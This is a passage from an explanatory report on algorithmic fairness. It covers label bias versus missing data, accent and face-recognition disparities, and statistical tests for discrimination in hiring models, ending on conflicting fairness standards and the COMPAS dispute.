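In six of the eight comparisons, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it with 20% of its positive labels flipped, but most of these differences were well within the variation between runs. The clearest difference was for unmarried people in the Adult data, where leaving them out made the gap 0.13 smaller. But leaving them out also gave a gap 0.07 smaller than including them with their original labels. These results are a good reason not to add badly labelled records, but weak evidence for excluding anyone. Ceccon and colleagues urge developers not to use their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

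### Limits of the comparison

The experiments treat the original labels as true. Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets unbiased, but they mean only that the sets are random samples of the original data. The Compas labels depend on who came to the attention of the police again, which may reflect discrimination. Any such bias is also in the test set, so the experiments measure only the effect of adding more bias.

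Deleting 80% of a group can also leave plenty of records. The NIH data had about 30,800 patients, 46% of them women, and Ceccon and colleagues used one X-ray from each. After the deletion, about 2,300 women remained in the training set, a small share of the data but enough to cover women by most standards. We can therefore infer little from the result about a group with 20 records. However, deleting every woman from the Adult data widened the gap for all three types of model tested, to between 0.21 and 0.30.

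Some tests were too noisy to detect a moderate effect. In the German data, the original gap of 0.07 had a standard deviation of 0.13 across runs.

The answer also depends on the measure. Flipping positive labels to negative directly lowers the true positive rate, so the gap in that rate is especially sensitive to this kind of label bias. Ceccon and colleagues also compared balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, and found the opposite result for the skin photographs. Deleting 80% of the images of very dark skin moved the gap in balanced accuracy from −0.01 to 0.04, while flipping 20% of the positive labels moved it only to 0.01.

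### When a group's share of the data matters

According to the formula above, leaving a group out does harm when the same inputs imply different outcomes for that group than for others. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a related hypothesis in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, that a group's share of the data matters only if the model represents that group differently from others. A model's representation of a case is the list of numbers it computes just before its final prediction.

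The simplest experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green, which a model had to classify as odd or even. Reducing the share of one colour in the data hardly changed accuracy on that colour, but reducing the share of digits above five sharply lowered accuracy on those digits. Odd green digits have the same shapes as odd red ones, so training on one colour helps a model classify the other, whereas training on 1 and 3 does little to help it classify 7 and 9.

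They then used chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. For each grouping, such as patients' sex or the type of X-ray view, they made 11 equal-sized datasets, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They used each dataset to retrain the last layer of an existing model. Changing the mix of patients' ages made no difference to accuracy on the X-rays. On the skin images, the model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when the retraining data included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor poor results for that group predicted whether adding more of its records would help.

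Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on the effect. Take cases with the same label, and let ε be the total variation distance between two groups' representations. If two models use the same representations but learned from different proportions of the groups, then

difference in accuracy for a group ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy.

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the proportions can alter a group's accuracy by at most four percentage points. A large ε allows a large effect but does not guarantee one. In the experiments, larger distances tended to go with larger effects.

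In two large radiology models, balancing the data by X-ray view or procedure raised average accuracy across groups by two to three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. These effects are modest partly because most of each model was already trained. When Alloula and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch, the effects were up to ten times as large. They also warn that their groups were coarse, so a result for "White" and "non-White" patients may not hold for a particular ethnic group.

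Studies that only compare a model's results for each group with that group's share of the training data can therefore mislead. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the best results for patients aged 40 to 64 and worse results for younger and older patients, who were rarer in the training data. But X-rays of older patients may be harder to read, so adding more of them might not close the gap.

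*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) examined the labels on another X-ray collection, in which 78.2% of patients were White and 7.1% were Black. Radiologists disagreed about equally often for every group, so the study concluded that label errors were unlikely to be a major cause of its model's uneven performance. Equal disagreement is reassuring about random errors, but it cannot rule out shared ones, because radiologists who all miss the same disease in the same group will still agree with one another.

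### Accents and the number of speakers

Speech recognition labels are reliable because a transcriber can usually check what someone said, but accents change how words sound. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found no consistent gap between men and women across three datasets. In one dataset, two models' error rates for Latino speakers were about six percentage points above average. According to *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026), the widely used model Whisper identified all of the Midwestern English as English, but only 61.4% of the Malaysian-accented English.

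More recordings do not always help a model understand accents missing from its training data. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) trained models on American speakers and tested them on people whose first language was Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic or Vietnamese. With five hours of recordings, the models got 17.3% of characters wrong when trained on five speakers and 15.7% when trained on 15. When all the recordings came from one person, the error rate stayed at about 20%, even with 40 hours of speech.

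Replacing a few of the American speakers with Irish, British, Canadian or New Zealand speakers brought little further benefit. But this was a weak test of accent diversity, because at most four of the 20 speakers had a non-American accent, and none had an accent that appeared in the test data. Recordings of Hindi speakers might still help Hindi speakers. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) notes that standard datasets contain hardly any speech from people who stutter or have Parkinson's disease.

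### Skin cancer on lighter and darker skin

The skin cancer study by Morales-Forero and colleagues appears to show serious harm from missing data. All five of its models were trained mostly on light skin, and when they flagged a lesion as malignant, they were right less often for darker skin than for lighter skin. For ResNet-50, the gap was 41 percentage points.

Most of that gap arose because cancer was rarer among the test images of darker skin, an effect that *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* also warns about. On darker skin, ResNet-50 found 79% of the malignant lesions and wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless ones. If 74% of the lesions on darker skin had been malignant, as on lighter skin, instead of 33%, the share of correct flags would have been

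(0.74 × 79%) / (0.74 × 79% + 0.26 × 41%) ≈ 84%.

That is close to the 90% for lighter skin, so only about five or six points of the gap reflect the model's own error rates. None of the five models had a significantly different AUC between skin types, and AUC does not depend on how common the disease is. But the test included only 58 lesions on darker skin, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

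Morales-Forero and colleagues did not vary the training data, so their study cannot show how much adding images of darker skin would help. Adding them would probably help somewhat, because the training collection leaves out types of lesion that are common on darker skin, and a model cannot learn about those from more pictures of light skin.

### Face recognition

*Gender Shades* (2018) did much to raise concern about missing groups. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that predicted a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to examine demographic differences in face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec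 software*.

Face recognition programs compare photographs to decide whether they show the same person. NIST used 18.27 million images in its first tests, in 2019. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between demographic groups persist in the September 2026 results. Biometric Update reports in *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* that such differences are shrinking among the newest programs that estimate a person's age.

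In face recognition, the label is a person's identity, which prejudice is unlikely to distort, so missing data is a more plausible cause of harm than biased labels. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* separates two kinds of error. False negatives, in which a program fails to match two photographs of the same person, often come from poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark skin. False positives, in which it matches photographs of two different people, occur even with excellent photographs and can arise because a group was underrepresented in the training data. New training data might therefore reduce false positives, but better lighting might be a more effective way to reduce false negatives.

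False positives in face recognition can lead to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States as of March 2026.

In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the program that police use to search their national database. The laboratory searched about 180,000 photographs, with equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex, for people who were not among them. At a threshold of 0.8, the program returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

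At a threshold of 0.9, the program made no false matches, but it found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database, compared with 99.9% with no threshold. At 0.9, it found 98% of the Asian people, 91% of the White people and 87% of the Black people. The change in threshold therefore removed the disparity in false matches but left one in the share of people found.

The test measured the program's outputs and did not investigate their cause. The program dates from 2020. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that a newly purchased replacement has settings at which performance does not vary significantly between groups. This shows that such gaps can be avoided, but it does not show whether better training data closed them.

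### Whether to add records or correct labels

Adding records from a missing group is a sensible first remedy when the labels are reliable and the group looks, sounds or behaves differently in ways that matter for the task. Accents and faces probably meet both conditions. The new records should come from many different people and be real. Morales-Forero and colleagues chose not to artificially darken pictures of light skin because this does not reproduce the texture and pigmentation of dark skin or how lesions look on it.

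When labels record past decisions or a poor proxy outcome, adding more records labelled the same way will mostly repeat the error. In the health-cost case, changing the label without adding any patients nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group.

Developers who are unsure can run a small version of these experiments by replacing half of a group's training records with records from other groups and retraining the model. If results for the group hardly change, collecting more of the same records is unlikely to help much. But the test labels must be trustworthy. If they contain the same bias as the training labels, a model trained with fewer of the group's records may score worse simply because it repeats less of that bias.

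For this reason, Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled records from disadvantaged groups for testing before using them for training. Some problems need both broader data and more reliable labels. For skin cancer, developers need more photographs of darker skin and biopsies to confirm the diagnoses. Only some of the lesions in the Bogotá collection had been biopsied.

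## How can a test show that a model repeats past discrimination?

A model can treat groups differently because of biased labels, missing records or real differences between the groups. No single test can tell these causes apart, so testers combine several. Some tests compare results for whole groups, some change the details in an application that indicate group membership and compare the scores, and others examine the labels or inputs directly.

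The invented hiring example is useful here because we know who was qualified. Recruiters accepted 80% of the qualified applicants in group A and 60% of those in group B, so overall they selected 40% of the 8,000 applicants in group A and 30% of the 2,000 in group B. The model under test copies the recruiters' decisions exactly.

### Comparing selection rates

A selection-rate test needs only the model's decisions and each person's group. The tester divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. For example, if one group's rate is 30% and the highest is 40%, the ratio is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

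A low ratio can arise by chance, so Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, also require the difference to be statistically significant. They use a pooled z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and n₁ are the group's selection rate and number of applicants, s₂ and n₂ are those of the most selected group, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If the groups really had equal chances, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. In the example, recruiters accepted 3,800 of 10,000 people, so p is 0.38 and

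z = (0.30 − 0.40) / √(0.38 × 0.62 × (1/2,000 + 1/8,000)) ≈ −8.2.

The model fails both parts of the test. With 80 applicants in group A and 20 in group B, the same selection rates would give a ratio of 0.75, but z would be only −0.8, so the tester could not rule out chance.

A large and real difference can also pass the four-fifths rule. If a model accepts 50% of 10,000 people in one group and 45% of 10,000 in another, the second group gets 500 fewer places and z is about −7, but the ratio of selection rates is 0.9, above the 0.8 threshold. The rule is especially lenient when the model accepts most people. Selection rates of 90% and 75% give a ratio of 0.83, although the second group's rejection rate is two and a half times the first's.

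In December 2026, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved a final rule rescinding the Uniform Guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that employers can still be liable for selection methods with discriminatory effects. Testers can keep using the four-fifths ratio as a rough measure, whatever its legal status.

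The test's main weakness is that it ignores qualifications. Fair recruiters could produce the same result if fewer people in group B were qualified. A bad model can also pass. For example, a model that accepted the right people in group A and a random 40% of group B would have a ratio of 1, even though half the people it accepted in group B were unqualified.

### Comparing error rates

An error-rate test takes qualifications into account by comparing decisions with labels. The tester calculates the true positive rate and false positive rate for each group and looks for gaps between groups. The result depends on where the labels came from. The table compares the model that copies the recruiters with a fair model that accepts all qualified applicants and no others.

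| | Model that copies the recruiters | Fair model |
|---|---|---|
| **True positive rate, scored against past decisions** | 100% in A, 100% in B | 100% in A, 100% in B |
| **False positive rate, scored against past decisions** | 0% in A, 0% in B | 16.7% in A, 28.6% in B |
| **True positive rate, scored against actual qualification** | 80% in A, 60% in B | 100% in A, 100% in B |
| **False positive rate, scored against actual qualification** | 0% in A, 0% in B | 0% in A, 0% in B |

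The discriminating model shows no gap of any kind between the groups when it is scored against the past decisions. The fair model does show a gap, because it accepts 800 of the 4,800 people whom recruiters rejected in group A and 400 of the 1,400 they rejected in group B, and the test counts all of these acceptances as mistakes. A developer who trusted the past decisions would wrongly conclude that the fair model was too generous to group B and might change it.

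If the labels are biased, error rates measured against them are biased too. Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias is likely to go unnoticed when the training and test data share it, as they usually do. An error-rate test is much more informative when its labels come from a source such as a biopsy rather than from past decisions that may have been discriminatory.

### Checking the labels against a second outcome

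The labels themselves can be tested if there is another measure of the same thing. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they compared health-cost scores with patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. The employer in the example could use a skills test:

1. Give the test to a random sample of new applicants from each group.
2. Have someone mark it without seeing names, and keep the results from the recruiters until they have made their decisions.
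3. Among the people who pass, compare the share that recruiters accepted in each group.

If the employer tests 400 people from each group, about 200 in each will pass. Of those who pass, recruiters will have accepted about 160 in group A and 120 in group B. The z-test gives about −4.4, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. This is evidence that the recruiters discriminated, which comparing selection rates could not provide.

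The sample must include people whom the recruiters accepted, because testing only the rejected applicants and comparing how many good ones each group contains can mislead. If fair recruiters turn down a fifth of the qualified people in each group, the group with more qualified people will also have more of them among its rejected applicants.

A second outcome helps only if it does not share the first one's bias. Supervisors' ratings may reflect the same prejudice as recruiters' decisions. Even diagnoses are imperfect because, as Ceccon and colleagues note, doctors underdiagnose patients who have trouble getting care. In the health-cost case, underdiagnosis could have hidden some of the illness among Black patients. Ceccon and colleagues recommend that developers look for several possible labels and use both statistics and expert knowledge to choose among them.

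If testers have no second outcome, they can compare the labels of people with similar recorded qualifications. Isley and colleagues checked the admissions scores for a gender gap this way and found that men scored 0.17 points higher than women with similar qualifications, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.41. That range includes zero, which is reassuring, but the method can miss discrimination that had already affected the qualifications, such as a biased reference from a former employer.

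### Matched-pair tests

Matched-pair tests, which change only the signs of group membership, need no labels, so biased labels can't distort them.

The method comes from field experiments on employers. In one of the best known, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Isley and colleagues recount that applications with names such as Lakisha and Jamal received significantly fewer replies than those with names such as Emily and Greg. Patrick Kline and colleagues later sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues cite that study's finding of discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions.

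Testing a model is easier. An employer might notice two identical applications, and may reply to one for reasons unrelated to its contents. A tester can give a model both versions of an application and repeat this for thousands of others:

1. Collect or write applications, including some from people who do not suit the job.
2. Make a version of each for every group, keeping the qualifications the same.
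3. Run the model on all the versions.
4. Compare the scores and decisions within each pair.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) explains why a test should include unsuitable applicants. Without them, a tester would see when a model wrongly marks down a good applicant from one group, but not when it wrongly promotes a weak applicant from another. Most of the team work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

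The analysis should use the pairs. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs. The model accepts 400 of the male versions and 380 of the female versions. An ordinary z-test treats these as two unrelated samples and gives a z of 0.9, which is not significant. But suppose the decision was the same in 960 pairs, while in 30 the model accepted only the male version and in 10 only the female version. McNemar's test uses just the pairs that differ:

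(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10.

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and a value of 10 or more would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. For scores instead of decisions, Yashwant and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one version in each pair tends to score higher than the other.

An average difference near zero doesn't rule out a problem. If a change of name moves half the applicants up three places in a ranking and the other half down three, the average change is zero even though the name affected everyone. Yashwant and colleagues therefore also measure the average size of the change, ignoring its direction. In their trial with 100 invented applicants and five jobs, changes in score stayed within their limits for every group, while the ranking measures gave a few borderline warnings. One was for the neutral applications, which contained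 no signs of any group, so it can't have been evidence of discrimination.

A good control is to swap one man's name for another man's. If scores change as much as they do when a woman's name replaces a man's, the model is unstable, but the test has not shown a preference for either sex.

### Changing too little or too much

A name is often only one of many signs of group membership. Isley and colleagues also changed pronouns, titles such as "Mr", family terms such as "daughter", job titles such as "waitress", and membership of fraternities and sororities. They had to make these changes in letters of recommendation as well as in the applicant's own writing. If a tester changes the name but a referee still writes "she", the model receives conflicting signs, and its response may not fully show how it treats real women.

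Even thorough changes leave some clues to group membership, including facts about a person's life. The model in the earlier two-neighbourhood example does not use names, so a matched-pair test that changes only names would find no difference. The tester could change the neighbourhood too, but would then have to decide whether it is a sign of group membership or a legitimate reason for a lower score.

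Changing a name can also change the nationality, age or social class it may suggest. Applicants' home countries were prominent in the master's applications, so Isley and colleagues replaced each name with that of a past applicant of the chosen gender from the same country. Otherwise, a French applicant given a Korean name might have scored differently because the name did not fit the rest of the application.

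Many testers now use language models to write the different versions, but a model asked to write a woman's résumé may also make her achievements sound less impressive. Yashwant and colleagues first generate a résumé with no signs of group membership, then add one sign at a time with instructions to keep the qualifications the same. They also recommend using different families of language model to write and to score applications, since a model may give higher scores to writing in its own style. Someone still has to check that the versions are equivalent.

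A gap in a matched-pair test shows that the model responds to signs of group membership, but not why. Missing information can cause such a gap even when the labels are fair, as the admissions data showed, and forcing the gap to zero can then do harm. Isley and colleagues averaged each applicant's predicted scores for the male and female versions, which guarantees a gap of zero. This removed the slight advantage the original model gave women, and the resulting models admitted fewer women and a less academically prepared class than models trained on the officers' 396 measures.

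### Testing decisions one at a time

Group averages can't tell a rejected applicant whether signs of group membership affected the decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a version of the matched-pair test for individual decisions. The tester lists the group columns and their known proxies, sets them to the values of the advantaged group, and runs the model again. If s(x) is the original score and s(x′) the new one, the shift is

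Δ = s(x) − s(x′).

Suppose applicants need 60 points. One has 55 and would have 63 after the change, so the shift is −8 and the decision changes. Another has 30 and would have 38, which is the same shift, but would be rejected either way. Barach flags only the first applicant, because a shift affects the outcome only if it moves the score across the threshold.

This helps a company decide which cases to review. In a trial on the Adult census data, which treated a high income as success in a job application, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the strongest signal found 55% of the people whom the method counted as harmed. Reviewing by group membership found 6%. But the method counts people as harmed when changing the listed features would reverse their rejection, so the trial could not detect harm from proxies missing from the list, as Barach acknowledges. Correcting the flagged decisions raised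 the impact ratio but left it below 0.8, because features such as education also carried some information about group membership.

### Measuring proxies and label bias in the data

The Data Bias Profile, a set of measures by Ceccon and colleagues, is meant to reveal problems before anyone builds the final model. One measure is the difference between two groups' shares of the data, which is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points in the hiring example. The others concern proxies and labels.

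Proxy strength is the AUC of a classifier that predicts group membership from the model's other inputs, as in the experiments with flipped labels. In the neighbourhood example, 95% of qualified applicants in group A live in the north and 80% of those in group B live in the south. If we pick one person from each group at random, neighbourhood ranks them correctly 76% of the time and ties 23% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

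0.76 + 0.23 / 2 = 0.875.

A single postcode field can be a strong proxy. In Ceccon and colleagues' datasets, the AUC for predicting a protected attribute was 0.69 for race in Compas, 0.79 for age in the German loan data and 0.98 for race in the Crime data. When they removed the feature most closely linked to marital status from the Adult data, the gap between groups shrank sharply. Removing the feature most closely linked to race from Folktables, where proxies are weak, hardly changed the gap.

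A high AUC means that the model could repeat past discrimination if the labels are biased. It does not show that the labels are biased or that the model uses the proxies. Developers also should not automatically remove everything that predicts the group. Isley and colleagues point out that if no information about gender remains, men and women must be admitted in proportion to their numbers among applicants, even when one group is better qualified.

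The measure of label bias is the separation difference. It tests whether a model separates positive from negative labels less well for the disadvantaged group. Let AUC(a, b) be the chance that a model scores a random positive case from group a above a random negative case from group b, counting ties as half. For an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B,

separation difference = ½ × [ (AUC(A, B) − AUC(B, A)) + (AUC(A, A) − AUC(B, B)) ].

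Take a model that knows who is qualified and which group they belong to, but not why recruiters rejected some qualified people. It gives qualified applicants a score of 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, and everyone else 0. Compared with the past decisions, its results are:

- AUC(A, B) = 1, because every accepted person in A scores above every rejected person in B.
- AUC(B, A) = 0.833, because 800 of the 4,800 rejected people in A score above everyone in B.
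- AUC(A, A) = 0.917.
- AUC(B, B) = 0.857.

The separation difference is ½ × (0.167 + 0.060) ≈ 0.11. If recruiters had accepted 80% of qualified people in both groups, it would have been zero.

The measure would also be zero for the model that copies the recruiters exactly, because that model scores every accepted person above every rejected person, so all four values are 1. The measure detects bias that looks like random error but misses bias that follows a pattern the model can learn, and prejudice often follows a pattern. Ceccon and colleagues tested the measure by flipping positive labels at random, which creates the kind of bias it can detect, but it still barely rose for the Compas data.

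A positive value does not prove that the labels are biased either, since an outcome may be harder to predict for one group. Ceccon and colleagues describe the profile as an early prototype and set no thresholds for an acceptable value. The profile is most useful for comparing datasets and deciding which labels to investigate first.

### How many people a test needs

A test with too few people will usually find nothing, even when a model discriminates. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total number needed:

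n = [ (1.96 + 0.84) × (σ₁ + σ₂) / gap ]²

The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the stated size. For selection rates, each group's σ is √(s × (1 − s)), where s is its selection rate. To detect the difference between 40% and 30%, σ₁ is 0.490 and σ₂ is 0.458, so

n = [ 2.8 × 0.948 / 0.10 ]² ≈ 705,

or just over 350 people per group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

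The formula assumes that the tester can choose how many people to take from each group. If group B makes up 20% of the sample, as it does among the applicants, the total rises to about 1,060. If it makes up 7%, the total is roughly 2,600.

Detecting a gap in error rates takes more people than detecting a gap of the same size in selection rates, because each error rate uses only some of the applicants. The true positive rate, for example, uses only qualified ones. If half of applicants are qualified, detecting a difference between true positive rates of 80% and 70% takes about 1,155 people, compared with 705 for a ten-point gap in selection rates. In Singh and colleagues' own example of a model that predicts income, detecting a nine-point gap in selection rates took 855 people, and detecting a three-point gap in false positive rates took 6,540.

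Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. This minimum excludes the most erratic results, but with 30 people in each group, the z-test would still detect the gap between 40% and 30% only about one time in eight.

A finding of "no significant difference" is a poor basis for calling a model fair. The usual test assumes the model is fair and looks for evidence that it isn't, so a developer's unfair model is more likely to pass when the sample is small. Singh and colleagues suggest that companies testing their own models might instead assume that the gap between groups exceeds a stated limit, and call the model fair only if the data show otherwise.

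### Testing many groups at once

Testing more groups, jobs or versions of an application raises the chance of a false alarm. If a fair model goes through 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sets a stricter standard. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups had equal chances. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with a limit of 5% × k / (number of tests). All results up to the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit count as significant. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count. Without the correction, the fourth would also count because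 it is below 0.05.

The correction can change the conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule and the z-test to each of hundreds of positions whose applicants had played Pymetrics' games. Before correction, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants and 6.1% on Hispanic applicants. After correction, the figures were 10.6% and 0.8%. Much of the apparent adverse impact on Hispanic applicants may therefore have been chance, while the evidence of adverse impact on Black applicants remained strong.

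Some of the discarded results were probably real, since a stricter standard also misses more real effects. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, because an agency can choose to investigate a particular employer. A tester can limit the problem by deciding in advance which comparisons matter most and using the rest to look for leads.

### What open toolkits automate

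Free software does most of the arithmetic for comparing groups. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes one such program, also called Aequitas. The user uploads a table of decisions, labels and group membership and picks a reference group. The program calculates each group's selection rate and several error rates, then divides each rate by the reference group's. With the usual setting, it flags ratios below 0.8 or above 1.25. Officials who do not write code can use the web version.

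The choice of measure can decide whether a model passes. If two groups have true positive rates of 95% and 90%, the ratio is 0.95 and the model passes, but the same results give false negative rates of 5% and 10%, a ratio of 2, which fails. Early users told Saleiro and colleagues that it was hard to choose among so many measures, so the team added a decision tree to guide them.

Two other toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, also offer methods for reducing gaps. According to Yashwant and colleagues, none of the three is designed for matched pairs. Users can rearrange their data to fit the toolkits, but they lose the statistical advantage of comparing each application with its own altered version.

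The toolkits also take the uploaded labels as correct, so the employer in the example would still have to collect the skills-test results itself.

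## Which differences between groups count as discrimination?

A test can measure a difference between groups, but people have to decide whether the difference is wrong. In 1955 the Duke Power Company in the United States began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which made far fewer Black employees eligible. As Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) recount in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, the Supreme Court ruled this discriminatory in 1971 because the diploma had little to do with performance in the jobs. If the jobs had required a diploma, the same gap in eligibility would have been legal.

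Most of the standards that researchers have proposed for this judgement compare selection rates, error rates or the meaning of a score.

### What each standard protects

Under demographic parity, or equal selection rates, the model selects the same share of every group. Each group then receives places, loans or penalties in proportion to its size, whether or not the people selected are suitable.

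A system has equal error rates if its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same in every group. People with the same actual outcome are then equally likely to be misclassified, whichever group they belong to. For example, defendants who would not commit another crime should be equally likely to be labelled "high risk" whatever their race.

Scores are calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in every group. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point out that without calibration, a decision-maker has a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, gives defendants a score from 1 to 10. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women who scored 7 reoffended, compared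 with more than 60% of men with that score. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, so a judge who treated equal scores as equal risk would have been too harsh on women.

If a model gives only a yes or a no, testers can compare its positive predictive value (PPV) across groups. PPV is the share of flagged people who are true positives.

### Why the standards conflict

Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who actually have the outcome. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags N × p × TPR of them. For each correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people who don't have the outcome gives

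FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people. Its last column shows what happens if the model has equal error rates instead.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25%, same PPV | Base rate 25%, same error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 250 | 250 |
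| True positives | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| False positives | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| FPR | 20% | 6.7% | 20% |

If the positive predictive value (PPV) is the same in both groups, people without the outcome are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second. If the error rates are the same instead, 80% of flags are correct in one group and 57% in the other. The selection rates differ in both cases.

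In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to prove that equal PPV and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved a similar result for scores, that a score can be calibrated in both groups and also have the same average in each group for people with the same outcome only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

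Equal selection rates also conflict with the other two standards. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups share the same TPR and FPR but have different base rates, their selection rates can match only if TPR = FPR, which makes the model useless because it flags people with and without the outcome equally often. Equal selection rates conflict with calibration because a calibrated score must average 50% in one group and 25% in the other, so the two groups cannot have the same scores. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no useful but imperfect score can meet any two of the three standards when base rates differ. They note that researchers had found similar conflicts in educational and employment tests by the 1970s.

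The conflict is smaller for better models. If PPV and TPR were both 90% in the example, the false positive rates would be 10% and 3.3%, a gap of about 7 points instead of 13. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites evidence that models can often come close to meeting several standards at once. It also gives an example of a model that predicts a quantity rather than a yes-or-no outcome and satisfies both calibration and balanced errors, even though the groups have different averages. The theorems therefore do not automatically extend to such models.

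### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems came from a dispute about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that the program was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares scores in Broward County with arrests over the next two years, counting a score of 5 or more as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
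| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and its critics applied different standards to much the same figures. ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also disputed ProPublica's conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, and Chouldechova reports that they found the scores well calibrated.

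The identity implies that if Black defendants had the same PPV and TPR as White defendants but kept their own base rate, their false positive rate would be about 38%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for roughly 15 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates.

That explanation does not make the gap harmless. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which a high score brings a longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is

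(longer sentence − shorter sentence) × difference in false positive rates.

If a high score added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than White defendants who did not. Criminal records do not fully explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova accounted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

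Lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to match White defendants' while keeping PPV equal would raise the share of Black reoffenders that COMPAS misses from 28% to about 70%. Chouldechova suggests it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ, for example by using a different threshold for each group.

### The case for one threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. They reject equal error rates as a standard because groups with different mixes of high-risk and low-risk people will have different error rates even when the rule treats equally risky people alike.

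Suppose everyone has either a 60% or a 20% chance of reoffending, and a court detains everyone above 50%. Each group has 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk, all detained | 50 | 20 |
| People at 20% risk, all released | 50 | 80 |
| Detained people who would not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| All people who would not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
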